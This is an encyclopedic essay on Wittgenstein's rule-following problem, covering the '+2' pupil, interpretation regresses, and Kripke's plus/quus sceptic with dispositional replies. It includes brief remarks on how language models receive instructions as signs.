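# Following a rule: interpretation or learned seeing of signs

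## What it is to follow a rule

Rule-following, a topic in the philosophy of language and mind, concerns what happens when someone applies a general instruction to a new case, and what makes the result right or wrong. Most of the modern discussion goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, and in particular to its example of a pupil in §185. The pupil has learned to write out series of numbers on command. At the order "+1" he writes the natural numbers, at "+2" the even ones, and he has done well in exercises and tests up to 1000. Then his teacher asks him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

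The teacher protests that the pupil was supposed to add two. The pupil is puzzled, because he thought that was how he was meant to do it. He might even point to the series and reply, "But I went on in the same way." Repeating the old examples will not help, since he agrees with them all. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil naturally takes the order as other people would take an order to add 2 until they reach 1000, then 4 until they reach 2000, with the step growing by 2 at each further thousand. He likens the pupil to someone who responds to a pointing hand by looking from the finger-tip back towards the wrist.

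The teacher's rule can be written as the function f(x) = x + 2 for every x, and the pupil's as g(x) = x + 2 for x below 1000, x + 4 from 1000 up to 2000, and so on. Everything the pupil wrote in his tests fits both. Wittgenstein gives a shorter example in the *Blue Book*, a set of notes he dictated to his Cambridge class in 1933–34. A learner squares 1, 2, 3, 4 and writes 1, 4, 9, 16. The row fits n² and any number of other rules equally well. One of them is n² + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4), which gives the same four numbers and then 49 where squaring gives 25.

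### According with a rule and following it

Following a rule means doing what it requires because of the rule, while merely according with it means doing what it requires for whatever reason. Up to 1000, the pupil's answers accord with both "add 2" and his own odd rule, so his teacher cannot tell from that alone which rule he was following, if either.

The philosopher Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, distinguishes following a rule from only conforming to it, using the example of a parrot, or a machine, that makes the sounds "996, 998, 1000, 1002". The sounds conform to the rule "add 2", but the parrot has no sense that "1004" would be wrong after "1000", and no idea that there are such things as rules. A person who follows the rule is trying to add 2, and writes 1002 because the rule requires it.

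This does not require very much of the person. Child recalls reading the phrase "cometh the caring people of Chicago" and knowing at once that it was wrong, though he only later worked out that "cometh" is a singular form. He was following the rule before he could state it, because he already treated some uses as correct and others as incorrect. A chess player who cannot recite the rules but objects when an opponent moves a bishop the wrong way is in the same position. Using something as a rule is what counts. A judge uses the statute book this way when passing sentence, and would not substitute an anthropologist's record of how the nation deals with thieves.

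Child stipulates that his machine understands nothing, so the example cannot show that every machine is like the parrot. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models, also denies that a machine follows the rule of addition just because its output matches arithmetic, but for a different reason. It holds that a follower must belong to a practice in which others can evaluate and correct the performance. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), a study of artificial agents that developed their own signalling system during training, says that whether the agents follow their rule or merely accord with it "depends on one's philosophical commitments". That seems right as far as behaviour goes. An observer can check case by case whether behaviour accords with a rule, but saying that someone follows the rule explains why they acted as they did, and this requires an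 account of what it is to act "because of the rule".

The pupil's case also shows the difference between a sign and its meaning. A sign is the written, spoken or drawn thing that expresses a rule, considered apart from what it means. The mark "+2" is a sign, and so is a signpost. Teacher and pupil have the same sign in front of them but understand it differently. In §190 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein invents the sign "x!2", which someone might use to mean x² or 2x. If x = 3, the answer is 9 on the first meaning and 6 on the second, and the shape of the marks doesn't determine which is correct.

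Wittgenstein suggests that the life of a sign is its use, rather than something in the mind, such as an image, that gives the sign its meaning. He tests the idea of a mental image by replacing it with a painted one. A red square on a card next to the word "red" is another inert object, and it is hard to see why the two together should mean anything if the word alone did not.

### Two models of the follower

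The ordinary pupil, given the rule "+2", writes 1002 after 1000, presumably in part because of his lessons. Wittgenstein describes two ways of looking at such teaching, which correspond to two models of what a person does in following a rule.

On the consulting model, teaching supplies a rule, which the follower stores as an account of what the sign means. The follower finds the part that applies to the present case and derives the next step from it. People sometimes do this. Someone sent to fetch a red flower could carry a chart of colour names and coloured squares, find the square next to "red", and look for a flower to match. Someone who has to paint in Prussian Blue may well need such a chart. A chess player could look up the shape of a piece in one column of a table and its legitimate moves in the next. The account may also be a general instruction held in the mind. *Rule-Following and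 Intentionality* (2022), the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on the subject, quotes the philosopher Saul Kripke's description of such an instruction as "engraved on my mind as on a slate". The model is attractive because a short formula covers cases that nobody rehearsed, and the follower can check an answer against it and cite it when challenged.

On the model of learned seeing, training has changed the follower so that he takes the sign in a particular way directly, without looking anything up. The teaching is a drill, which Wittgenstein compares to installing an electric connection between a switch and a bulb. Told to choose a yellow ball from a bag, a person hears the words and takes a yellow ball, and possibly nothing else happened. Wittgenstein uses the order "imagine a yellow patch" to challenge the view that the person must first have pictured something yellow. Hardly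 anyone would say that a person must imagine one yellow patch to understand this order, and then a second to match it. The model is consistent with training leaving something in the brain that represents the rule, as long as the follower does not have to read it.

Wittgenstein grants that people sometimes do something worth calling interpretation before they obey a rule, and sometimes do not. In the strict sense he later gave the word, to interpret a rule is to replace one expression of it with another. The disagreement is over which case is basic. On one view, even someone who responds automatically after training is interpreting, but too quickly to notice. On the other, even someone who consults a chart before acting relies on a trained way of reading charts.

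### Four things to explain

Both models have to explain how a rule applies to new cases. The pupil, like everyone else, was taught with finitely many examples, but "+2" applies to more numbers than anyone will ever write down. According to §208 of *Philosophical Investigations*, teaching a rule "points beyond" the examples, unlike teaching a fixed list. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* turns this into a condition on theories of meaning, that whatever makes it true that a speaker means addition by "+" must determine the correct answer for every pair of numbers. It must therefore rule out alternatives such as Kripke's quus, a function that equals addition for small numbers and gives 5 otherwise. People who test language models face the same difficulty. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examines whether success on a finite set of unfamiliar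 test items justifies claiming that a model has mastered the pattern behind them, and reports tests of ten models on simple arithmetic functions, geometric concepts and a reasoning benchmark.

A model must also explain what makes writing 1004 a mistake rather than just a different response. The natural explanation is that the teacher meant the pupil to write 1002. In §186 Wittgenstein asks whether the teacher also meant him to write 1868 after 1866, 100036 after 100034, and so on without end. The teacher could reply that he meant a general instruction from which all these steps follow, but what follows from that instruction is the question in dispute. He can still say that he knew the pupil ought to write 1002, but §187 takes this to mean roughly that he would have answered "1002" if asked, just as someone might say he would have jumped into the water after a friend who fell in.

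Ginsborg's *Wittgenstein on Going On* (2020) describes two camps that disagree about what the example means for the ordinary idea of a rule. Kripke and Crispin Wright read it as part of a challenge to the idea that a rule someone has grasped settles the next step. John McDowell thinks the idea is sound and that Wittgenstein is attacking a false picture of it, on which someone outside practices like adding should be able to work out which rule a person follows. Ginsborg objects that both camps assume 1002 could be correct only by fitting a rule the pupil has already grasped. The pupil is still learning, and he copied numerals with the teacher guiding his hand and wrote out the natural numbers before anyone introduced the sign "+1". On her reading, 1002 is correct because it fits what he wrote before, without a rule mediating the fit, and a child can recognise that fit before having the concept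 of adding two. This agrees well with how children learn to count, but the aberrant pupil is the hard case for it, because he also finds that his step fits.

Nobody who can count in twos stops to deliberate at 1000. "I obey the rule blindly", Wittgenstein writes in §219 of *Philosophical Investigations*, and a few remarks later he adds that one does not wait for the rule to whisper what comes next. Learned seeing readily accounts for this immediacy, whereas on the consulting model the follower must look something up without noticing. But a model of the follower also has to allow for application that is not immediate. One person may say that a length just looks like a yard, while another estimates that a building is sixty feet high by counting four storeys and allowing fifteen feet for each.

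Finally, people who follow rules give reasons, and a model of rule-following has to account for the part those reasons play. Suppose someone has to paint a red patch and, when asked why he chose that colour, points to a sample labelled "red". Wittgenstein observes that if the painter copied the sample, his answer describes the route he took, but if he painted the patch automatically and pointed to the sample afterwards, the same answer describes a route he could have taken.

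A person's reasons for applying a rule as he does also run out. Child imagines a questioner who keeps asking the writer to justify 1002. The writer's reason is that he is adding 2 and the rule requires 1002 here. He thinks it requires 1002 because the rule means writing 2, 4, 6, 8 and then doing the same thing at each step. Asked why 1002 counts as the same thing, he can only answer, "It just is." Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, whom Child is answering, argue that if people apply rules without reasons at this basic level, there is no longer a difference between following a rule and merely according with it. Child replies that the writer has run out of reasons for thinking that the rule requires 1002, but still has a reason for writing 1002, namely that the rule requires it. This reply distinguishes the writer from the parrot, but it explains less about how he got to 1002, because a person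 who wrote the number by sheer drill could give the same answers.

### Three questions in one

Someone who asks "Why 1002?" may want to know what makes 1002 the correct answer, what happened in the follower to produce it, or what justifies it against an objection.

The answer to one of these questions need not settle the others. *Philosophical Investigations* mentions calculating prodigies who get the right answer but cannot say how. Some process in them led to it, but they have no working to support it. The man who painted his red patch automatically has a good justification, but it played no part in what he did. And for all anyone can tell, the pupil who writes 1004 might have glanced at the last number and felt confident, just as his classmates did.

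Different kinds of evidence bear on the three questions. Wittgenstein points out that a claim about the cause of an action is a hypothesis based on repeated experience, while a person's statement of a reason is not. An experiment could therefore show that people continue a series without looking anything up, but leave open what makes 1002 correct. An argument that no inner state could fix the correct answer would still leave open whether people consult inner states. In §198 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein treats training as an explanation of how people came to react to signposts as they do, but not of what going by a signpost consists in. To explain that, he brings in a regular use of signposts, a custom.

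Consulting and learned seeing are primarily rival accounts of what happens in a person who follows a rule. The role of a shared practice mainly concerns what determines the correct answer, and a philosopher could combine either account with either view of practices.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

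Nobody writes the rules for these predictions by hand. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units, and its weights are numbers that set the strength of each connection. When the network makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further by training the model on selected datasets, rewarding outputs that people prefer, and rewarding correct answers in fields such as mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked.

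In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed after training, but its context, the text it receives when it answers, changes. The context can include the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the user's latest request. An instruction such as "answer in under fifty words" enters the network in the same form as a pasted newspaper article, as a sequence of numbers that stand for pieces of text. The instruction is a sign, like the "+2" in front of the pupil, and whatever leads the network to treat it as an instruction has to come from training.

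## Following a rule by interpreting it

On the consulting model, a person following a rule works out what a sign means before acting on it. The ordinary word for this is "interpretation", which has a strict sense and a loose one, and much of the argument over the model depends on which sense is meant.

In the strict sense, which comes from §201 of *Philosophical Investigations*, to interpret a rule is to replace one expression of it with another. Both expressions are signs, so interpretation in this sense starts with one sign and ends with another. A teacher interprets "+2" by explaining it as "write every other number". A clerk interprets the word "dependants" on a form by looking it up in the guidance notes and working from the phrase given there, "children under eighteen", instead.

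People also use "interpretation" more loosely, for any understanding of a sign, whether or not a second sign is involved. In this sense, a driver who brakes at a red light has interpreted it as an order to stop, even if no words or pictures went through her head. Lane, in *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*, illustrates the ordinary use with an interpreter at the United Nations who is given a document in French and German and asks whether all of the words need interpretation or only some. The question makes sense because her client may read one of the two languages. In the interpreter's sense, many signs need no interpretation, since nobody has to interpret their own mother tongue.

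A philosopher who insists that every sign needs an interpretation must therefore mean something else by "interpretation", and Lane argues that nobody has made clear what. If "interpret" is just used to mean "understand", the claim is only that people must understand a sign in order to understand it, which does not explain how they do so.

### Orders and statutes

Much of the consulting model's appeal comes from cases where people plainly do interpret in the strict sense. A decorator whose instructions read "paint the door and window frames white" can't start on the door until she decides whether to paint the door itself or only its frame. She might reword the instruction as "paint the door, and paint the frames of the windows" or "paint the frames of the door and of the windows", ask her client which he meant, and work from the wording he picks.

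Courts do the same with statutes. In a lecture published in 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. A judge trying a cyclist might hold that "vehicle" in this rule means "motor vehicle", and acquit. Her ruling replaces one wording of the rule with another, and she can cite the new wording as the reason for her decision. Legislators, and more recently the developers who write rules for language models, try to prevent such disputes with definitions and examples.

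Hart held that words like "vehicle" have a core of settled cases, where there is nothing to argue about. He therefore did not think that a park keeper who turns back a lorry needs an interpretation, even if the judge needed one for the bicycle. The judge's ruling does not end all argument about the remaining cases. If someone rides an electric bicycle into the park, another judge will have to decide whether it is a motor vehicle.

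Wittgenstein makes a similar point about exactness in §88. The order "Stand roughly here" may work perfectly well. Someone could replace it with a chalk line around the spot, but the line has width, and nobody has specified what counts as overstepping it.

### The regress of interpretations

There is a four-step argument against the view that understanding a rule always consists in interpreting it, even when its meaning is not in doubt.

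1. A sign does not by itself fix how to apply it.
2. A person who understands the sign adds an interpretation, and this fixes how to apply it.
3. An interpretation is a further sign.
4. So the interpretation does not by itself fix how to apply it either, and the person needs another interpretation, which is also a sign, and so on without end.

In §85, Wittgenstein supports the claim about signs with the example of a signpost. A walker who sees it might still ask whether to keep to the road, take the footpath or go cross-country, and nothing on the signpost rules out walking in the opposite direction to its arm. A row of signposts or a trail of chalk marks would not help, because a walker could take those in more than one way too.

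The claim that understanding adds an interpretation comes from the consulting model. A sheep can look at the signpost and never learn the way to the village, so the walker must have something the sheep lacks. It seems natural to suppose that this is an account of what the sign means.

By the strict definition, an interpretation is a further sign, even when it is in someone's head. Kripke considers an instruction engraved on the mind, and *Rule-Following and Intentionality* gives the sceptic's answer that anyone who can read "+" in a deviant way can read the instruction in a deviant way as well. A mental picture can also be used in more than one way. In §139 Wittgenstein supposes that a drawing of a cube comes before someone's mind when they hear the word "cube". The drawing suggests a certain use, but the person could have used it differently.

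If this is right, a follower could never begin, because there would always be another interpretation to get through first. Even if the mind interpreted very fast, or all at once, as a defender of the model might reply, that would not explain what makes an answer correct. The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 can interpret "+2" by an unusual rule of his own, and under that interpretation he is right. Any other number he might have written would also be right under some interpretation and wrong under another. Wittgenstein concludes in §201 that there "would be neither accord nor conflict here". Even someone who had gone through the whole infinite series of interpretations would have found nothing in it that makes 1002 the correct answer.

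### The table with arrows

In §86, Wittgenstein describes a builder who shows his assistant a written word for a kind of stone. The assistant has a table with words in one column and pictures of the stones in the other. He finds the word, looks at the picture opposite, and fetches a stone of that shape. He learned to use the table through training, which may have included passing his finger across it from left to right.

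If the rows are block, pillar, slab and beam, the assistant, who reads straight across, goes from "block" to the picture of a block. Someone else could read the table on a slant, moving down one row each time and from the bottom row back to the top. Then "block" leads to the picture of a pillar, "pillar" to a slab, "slab" to a beam and "beam" to a block. There are 24 ways to pair the four words with the four pictures, each with its own picture, and the table, as a piece of card with marks on it, is compatible with all of them.

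The builder adds a diagram of four horizontal arrows to rule out the slanted reading. The diagram is a rule for using the table. It is also an interpretation in the strict sense, since it restates in arrows how the words and pictures go together. But the assistant has to read the arrows as well. An arrow from "block" to a picture might mean "fetch this one" or "fetch anything except this one". If the builders start using a fifth kind of stone, the four arrows do not determine where his finger should go on the new row. The builder could supply a key to the arrows, but then the assistant would have to know how to read the key.

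Wittgenstein asks whether the table was incomplete before anyone added the arrows showing how to read it. Vinten (2013), in *§86*, takes the answer to be no. The assistant was already fetching the right stones. In the next section of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein writes that one explanation may rest on another, but none needs another "unless we require it to avoid a misunderstanding". The arrows would help a new assistant who reads tables diagonally, but the old assistant never wondered how to read the table. In §84, Wittgenstein imagines a man who always checks for an abyss behind his front door before he goes through it, and other people can imagine this doubt without sharing it.

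So the premise that a sign does not fix its own application shows only that the assistant could have taken the table in another way. The claim that he needs something to exclude the other ways follows only if we also assume that understanding a table means adding an interpretation to it.

### McDowell's diagnosis

John McDowell rejects this assumption, which he calls "the mistaken idea that grasping a rule is always an interpretation" (quoted in McGinn, *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground*). McDowell thinks people accept it because they start by seeing a signpost as just a board on a pole. A board on a pole does not by itself determine which walks follow it and which don't, so it seems that something else must, and the signpost as interpreted looks like the obvious candidate.

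From there McDowell sees two options, both bad. One leads into the regress, so that nobody means anything in particular by a sign. The other tries to stop the regress with a special item, the meaning, which needs no interpretation. Lane quotes Wittgenstein's phrase for this from the *Blue Book*, "the last interpretation". McDowell objects that nothing justifies the exemption. If a signpost can point the way only under an interpretation, the same should hold for whatever people put in its place.

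McDowell avoids the choice by returning to the signpost. To someone unfamiliar with signposts, it may be only a board on a pole. But he says that once other people have brought a walker into the practice of using signposts, she can see which way to go from the signpost itself, without interpreting it. The claim that a sign does not fix its own application is then true of the bare object but not of the sign as trained people encounter it.

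McGinn shares much of McDowell's aim but suspects that he has let the special item back in. McDowell describes understanding a series as a definite state that sets in all at once, and in light of which it is completely settled what to write at each point. She cannot see how this differs from an idea Wittgenstein finds problematic in §195, that the whole future use is "in some sense present" when someone grasps a meaning. She also applies McDowell's view to the drawing of the cube. If he were right, the picture before the mind of a person with the usual training would force one application on her. But according to §140, our belief that the picture forced an application on us consisted in only one case occurring to us.

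The objection has some force against McDowell's positive picture, because he declines to give a theory of how training puts a person in such a state. But it does not undermine his diagnosis. McGinn does not defend the idea that grasping a rule is always an interpretation, and if only one use of the cube occurred to us, we had no need to interpret it.

Lane objects to looking for a false premise at all. Someone who concludes that no action ever accords with a rule must use words to do so, and using words is one of the abilities the conclusion denies. Lane therefore thinks that there is no intelligible conclusion to reason back from, and that the premise about interpretation is empty rather than false. Whether the premise is empty or false matters a good deal for how one reads Wittgenstein, but less for the consulting model, which depends on the premise being true.

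### Boghossian's inference problem

Suppose that someone found out what fixes the meaning of a rule, so that nobody had to interpret it. The follower would still have to get from the rule, which is general, to the case in hand. Paul Boghossian argues that this step leads to a regress of its own. Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, reconstructs the argument with a rule about e-mail, which a person accepts by forming an intention to act on it:

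- Rule: for every x, if x is an e-mail and you have just received x, answer it immediately.
- Premise: this is an e-mail that I have just received.
- Conclusion: answer it immediately.

She has to infer the conclusion. But according to Boghossian, inferring is itself following a rule, in this case the rule that from "if C, do A" and "C" you must conclude "do A". Applying this rule to what she has already accepted takes another inference, which requires another rule. If following a rule always requires inference, and inference always requires following a rule, nobody can follow a rule or infer anything.

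Lewis Carroll published a precursor of this argument in 1895, as a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but it does not yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise then asks why it should accept the conclusion. Achilles adds another premise of the same kind, and he is still adding them months later. Once a rule of inference is written down as a premise, it is one more thing to draw a conclusion from, so at some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion without adding another premise.

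The pupil could respond to "+2" as the tortoise responds to Achilles. The rule is to write n + 2 after any number n, and the last number was 1000, so he should write 1000 + 2. He can agree to all of that and still write 1004.

Boghossian's problem differs from Kripke's. Wright (2012) describes Kripke's problem as primarily about linguistic content, extending to rules because they have contents too. Boghossian can grant that a rule's content is settled and still raise his problem. Reiland uses this difference to explain an odd question in §219 of *Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein imagines a rule that traces the lines along which one should follow it through the whole of space, and then asks, "how would it help?" Such a rule would help a great deal if the only difficulty were settling what it requires.

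Boghossian considers three claims that one might give up: that accepting a rule is an intentional state (a state with a content, such as an intention), that following a rule requires inference, and that inference requires following a rule. He tries giving up the first. But a mere disposition to answer e-mails would not make answering them reasonable from the person's own point of view, and he thinks a process below awareness would be no better than a disposition. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian, broadly agrees that such processes do not help with reasoning that a person performs and can be aware of. The only solution Boghossian sees is to treat following a rule as primitive, so that it does not require inference.

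Reiland prefers to deny that inference requires following a rule, since it seems too intellectual a picture to have people appeal to a rule of inference whenever they draw a conclusion. Either way, the consulting model doesn't cover everything, because at some point the follower gets from what she has accepted to what she does without consulting a rule for that step.

### Wright's minor premise problem

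The person with the e-mail rule has to recognise that an e-mail has arrived before she can infer anything. Crispin Wright's problem concerns this recognition. *Rule-Following Without Reasons* (Wright 2007) describes a "modus ponens model" of rule-following, named after the inference from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q". Wright's example is castling in chess, a special move of the king and a rook. A player may castle if neither piece has moved, the squares between them are empty, and no opposing piece attacks the king or those squares. The player sees that these conditions hold, which gives him the minor premise, and concludes that he may castle. Someone who had never heard of castling could observe the same things about the board.

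A rule for "red", by contrast, would have to read "if x is …, it is correct to call x 'red'", and the only word that fits the gap is "red". To judge whether the condition holds, someone would already need the concept whose use the rule was supposed to guide. A colour chart only delays the problem by one step, because the condition becomes "x matches this sample" and a rule for "matches" would have the same gap.

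Pettit raises the same difficulty about "tool", "game", "smooth" and "crimson". People might define some of these and use the definition as a formula, but they must judge some properties without a definition, because otherwise each definition would depend on another without end.

Wright concludes that in such basic cases people follow rules without reasons. He means that no earlier judgement, made with other concepts, informs their judgement, not just that it comes at once, as a good move may come to an experienced chess player. A player's knowledge of the rule for castling underlies how he follows it, whereas a speaker's knowledge of the rule for "red" is just her competence with the word. On Wright's view, every case of following a rule, including castling, involves basic cases.

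This argument assumes that children do not have the concept red before they have a word for it. If they did, they could use the concept to judge the condition and would only have to learn which word goes with it. In §32 Wittgenstein criticises Augustine for describing children this way, as if they had arrived in a strange country already speaking another language. Wright admits that many philosophers of mind no longer feel bound to side with Wittgenstein here. But he notes that even a person who had concepts without words could not base every use of a concept on thoughts that use other concepts, so some of her thinking would still be blind in the same sense. He leaves open whether blind thinking of this kind involves following rules at all.

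### Miller's reply

Together, the two problems appear to make following a rule impossible. Alex Miller replies that they appear to do so only if we put a further step between accepting a rule and applying it, and that there is no such step. In the 2015 version of his reply, as Reiland describes it, the person still accepts her e-mail rule by having an intention with a definite content, but she applies the rule without making an inference. When Wittgenstein writes that he obeys the rule blindly, Miller takes "blindly" to mean without an interpretation, and so without appeal to a further rule about what to conclude from what. The person sees a new e-mail and answers it because of her intention, and custom and training sustain this transition.

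Miller's *Wittgenstein and the Possibility of Meaning* (2024) extends the reply to Wright's problem and to Kripke's. On this account, to understand an expression is to intend to exercise one's ability to use it in accord with its meaning. A speaker who calls a flower red would then be exercising an ability, without first having to judge the flower under some other concept. Miller does not try to reduce meaning to anything simpler, so his use of the word "meaning" in this formula is no objection to his account.

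A common objection to Miller is that he has turned following a rule into a mere causal process. Causes can link an intention to an act in the wrong way. Suppose that the thought of having to answer yet another e-mail makes a person's hand jerk, and the jerk sends a blank reply. Her intention caused her to answer, but she was not following her rule. Miller excludes such cases by requiring that the intention lead to the act in the right way, which he explains by appeal to custom and training. Reiland finds this unsatisfactory because excluding such cases does not answer the objection. A person who concludes from her rule and the arrival of an e-mail that she should answer takes the rule and the e-mail to support that conclusion, and a causal transition, even one that training sustains, does not seem to include this.

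On Boghossian's account, a person follows a rule only if she has accepted it, her acts are correct or incorrect by it, her acceptance explains what she does, and her acceptance makes what she does reasonable from her point of view. His 2025 review of Miller's book opens with this model, as a summary of the intuitive notion that Kripke had worked with. Miller can easily allow for the first three conditions. The disagreement is over whether a trained response can also be reasonable in the sense Boghossian requires.

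Child's answer about the writer of 1002 suggests that a person who replies to her e-mail because her rule requires it has a reason for replying, even if she has no further reason for the step from the rule to this e-mail. Carroll's dialogue gives some grounds for not demanding a further reason, because anything she offered in support of the step would be another premise, and she would still have to get from the premises to the reply.

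### How far the regress reaches

The regress of interpretations proves that a person cannot apply every sign by interpreting it. If she applies one sign by replacing it with another, and that one by replacing it with yet another, the series has to end with a sign that she applies without replacing it. The regress does not establish the much stronger claim that no application rests on an interpretation. It gives no reason to doubt that the decorator and the judge interpret signs.

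The argument also sets no limit on the length of a series of interpretations. An assistant could consult a table, a key to the table and a key to the key, as long as he reads the last of them without interpreting it. The series can end in different places for different people. A new assistant may need arrows that an old one ignores, and a park keeper who has turned away motor vehicles for twenty years may have to interpret his rule when the first electric bicycle arrives.

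The regress also does not settle what happens in someone who reads a sign without interpreting it. She may respond to it directly because of her training. Her brain may also process symbols she knows nothing about, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed, provided nothing in her brain has to interpret those symbols to understand them.

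## Whether anything in the follower fixes what the rule requires

A person who applies "+2" without interpreting it still gets the next number right or wrong. What she means by the sign seems to determine which number is right. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke argued that nothing in her mind, her brain or her past behaviour settles what she means. He was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and scholars still dispute how much of it Wittgenstein would have accepted.

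### Plus and quus

Suppose that Jones has done plenty of sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Everyone has done only finitely many sums, so everyone has some such limit, and 57 just keeps the figures small. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, given what she has always meant by "+", she should have answered 5. According to him, she has been using the sign for a function called quus, which Kripke writes as ⊕:

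- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5 otherwise

Every answer that Jones has ever given fits both functions.

The sceptic does not dispute arithmetic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which 125 is correct. In the arithmetical sense, 125 is the sum of 68 and 57 regardless of what anyone means by their words. In the metalinguistic sense, 125 is the correct answer to "68 + 57 = ?" only if "+" stands for addition. If Jones uses "+" for quus, she should answer 5.

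Kripke's sceptic grants Jones a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour, and asks which of these facts makes it true that she meant plus. This is different from asking how she knows what she meant. An anonymous letter has an author even if a detective never finds out who it was, but the sceptic thinks that in Jones's case there is no fact to find. He starts with her past because he can't put his question to her unless she understands the word "plus" now. But if no fact about her made it true that she meant plus then, no fact makes it true today.

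Kripke adds that whatever fact rules out quus must also show why Jones is justified in answering 125 and is not just guessing.

### Instructions, feelings and machines

Jones may protest that she learned a method, not a list of sums. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles, counts out y more, pushes the two heaps together and counts them all. Kripke's sceptic replies that by "count" she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more items. In that case the answer is 5. Jones has never counted a heap like that. Her instruction to count is one more sign that needs interpreting, so the regress of interpretations starts again.

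Even if meaning addition by "plus" feels a certain way, Jones could not work out from that feeling whether to say 125 or 5, any more than she could from a peculiar headache she had whenever she added.

Jones might also build an adding machine and say that she means whatever function it computes. But real machines break down. If hers prints 115 for 68 + 57, she can call this a malfunction only because she built the machine to add. For someone who wanted a machine that never carries, 115 would be the correct output. So she has to appeal to her own intention, which is what the sceptic was asking about.

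Kripke argues that we cannot answer the sceptic by saying that Jones meant addition because addition is simpler than quus. Simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about a matter of fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact about which function Jones meant.

### Three objections to dispositions

Many philosophers have tried to explain meaning through dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and Jones was disposed to answer 125 if asked, whether or not anyone asked him. On the simplest theory, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to answer with the sum. This theory counts what Jones would do as well as what he has done, and if it worked, it would explain meaning in terms a natural scientist could accept. Kripke makes three objections to it.

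The first is that Jones's dispositions don't cover all numbers. If she reads one digit a second, a number of ten billion digits would take her more than three hundred years to read. She would die first, so she has no disposition to give the sum of two such numbers. The sceptic can now redefine quus as a function that equals addition when both numbers have fewer than ten billion digits and gives 5 otherwise. Her dispositions fit this function as well as they fit addition.

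*Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes a reply by Simon Blackburn, who points out that a glass is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay on the way there. Jones might likewise have dispositions that she could never live to display. Paul Boghossian answers that the glass could be near Alpha Centauri and still be the same sort of glass, whereas Jones would need something like a brain the size of the universe to display those dispositions. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we don't conclude from this that she has the ability to be world champion.

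Jared Warren's 2020 reply appeals to the single steps Jones takes when she adds, so it does not require imagining her with a bigger brain. To work out 1,091 + 2,906, she adds 1 and 6, then 9 and 0, and so on until she has 3,997. However long two numbers are, she is disposed to carry out any single step of this kind. Warren says that the linked steps give her a "composite" disposition to produce the whole sum, even if she would die long before the last column. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, finds this promising, although he rejects dispositional theories for another reason. But the sceptic can suggest that Jones's method includes an extra rule, to write 5 when the numbers get long enough, so that carrying on adding columns would be a mistake. Warren accepts that his answer depends on first explaining what makes something a mistake.

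Kripke's second objection concerns mistakes. Smith regularly forgets to carry, and when someone asks her for 19 + 19, she writes 28. We would naturally say that she means addition and has made a mistake. But on the simple theory, she means whatever function her answers follow. That function adds each column without carrying, so 28 is correct.

Kripke's third objection applies even to people who never make mistakes. Suppose Jones always gives the sum, and someone asks her to justify the answer 125. "That's what I say when I see those signs" may predict her answer well, but it doesn't justify it. If she meant addition, she should say 125, whether or not she will. Kripke calls the relation of meaning to future action "normative, not descriptive".

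Philosophers disagree about how much this "should" involves. Anandi Hattiangadi, like Glüer and Wikforss, denies that meaning something by a word obligates a speaker regardless of what she wants. Guardo needs only a weaker "should", which applies to Jones if she wants to tell the truth. Defenders of dispositions accept this weaker "should", because they agree that some uses of a word are correct and others are not. So they still have to explain how a fact about what Jones would do makes one answer the correct one.

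### Warren's normal conditions

Warren deals with mistakes by counting only some of a speaker's dispositions. On his theory, Jones means addition by "+" if her disposition to answer with the sum is general and stable in normal conditions. Conditions are normal when nothing like drunkenness, exhaustion or strange chemicals is interfering with her thinking. Her disposition is general if she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases, and stable if the share of other answers shrinks towards zero as she keeps trying. Smith's answer of 28 is then a mistake if she nearly always gets 38 when she is rested and checks her work. Warren's definitions do not mention meaning, so they are not openly circular.

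Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, applies the stability condition to "temporal quaddition", the rule of quadding on prime-numbered attempts and adding on all others. Suppose Jones works out 68 + 57 over and over, and always gets 125. If she meant temporal quaddition, she got the prime-numbered attempts wrong, because the rule required 5. But primes make up 25 per cent of the first hundred numbers and under 8 per cent of the first million, and their share keeps falling towards zero. By Warren's test, Jones therefore also has a stable disposition to follow temporal quaddition.

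Warren could add that Jones means whichever function her answers fit best. But then people could not be consistently wrong in normal conditions, and Berg argues that they can. A woman who has never learned to tell elms from beeches may call both "elm" even when she is well rested and the light is good. She knows that they are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them, so she is making mistakes. Warren's theory implies that she means elm or beech by "elm" and so makes no mistakes.

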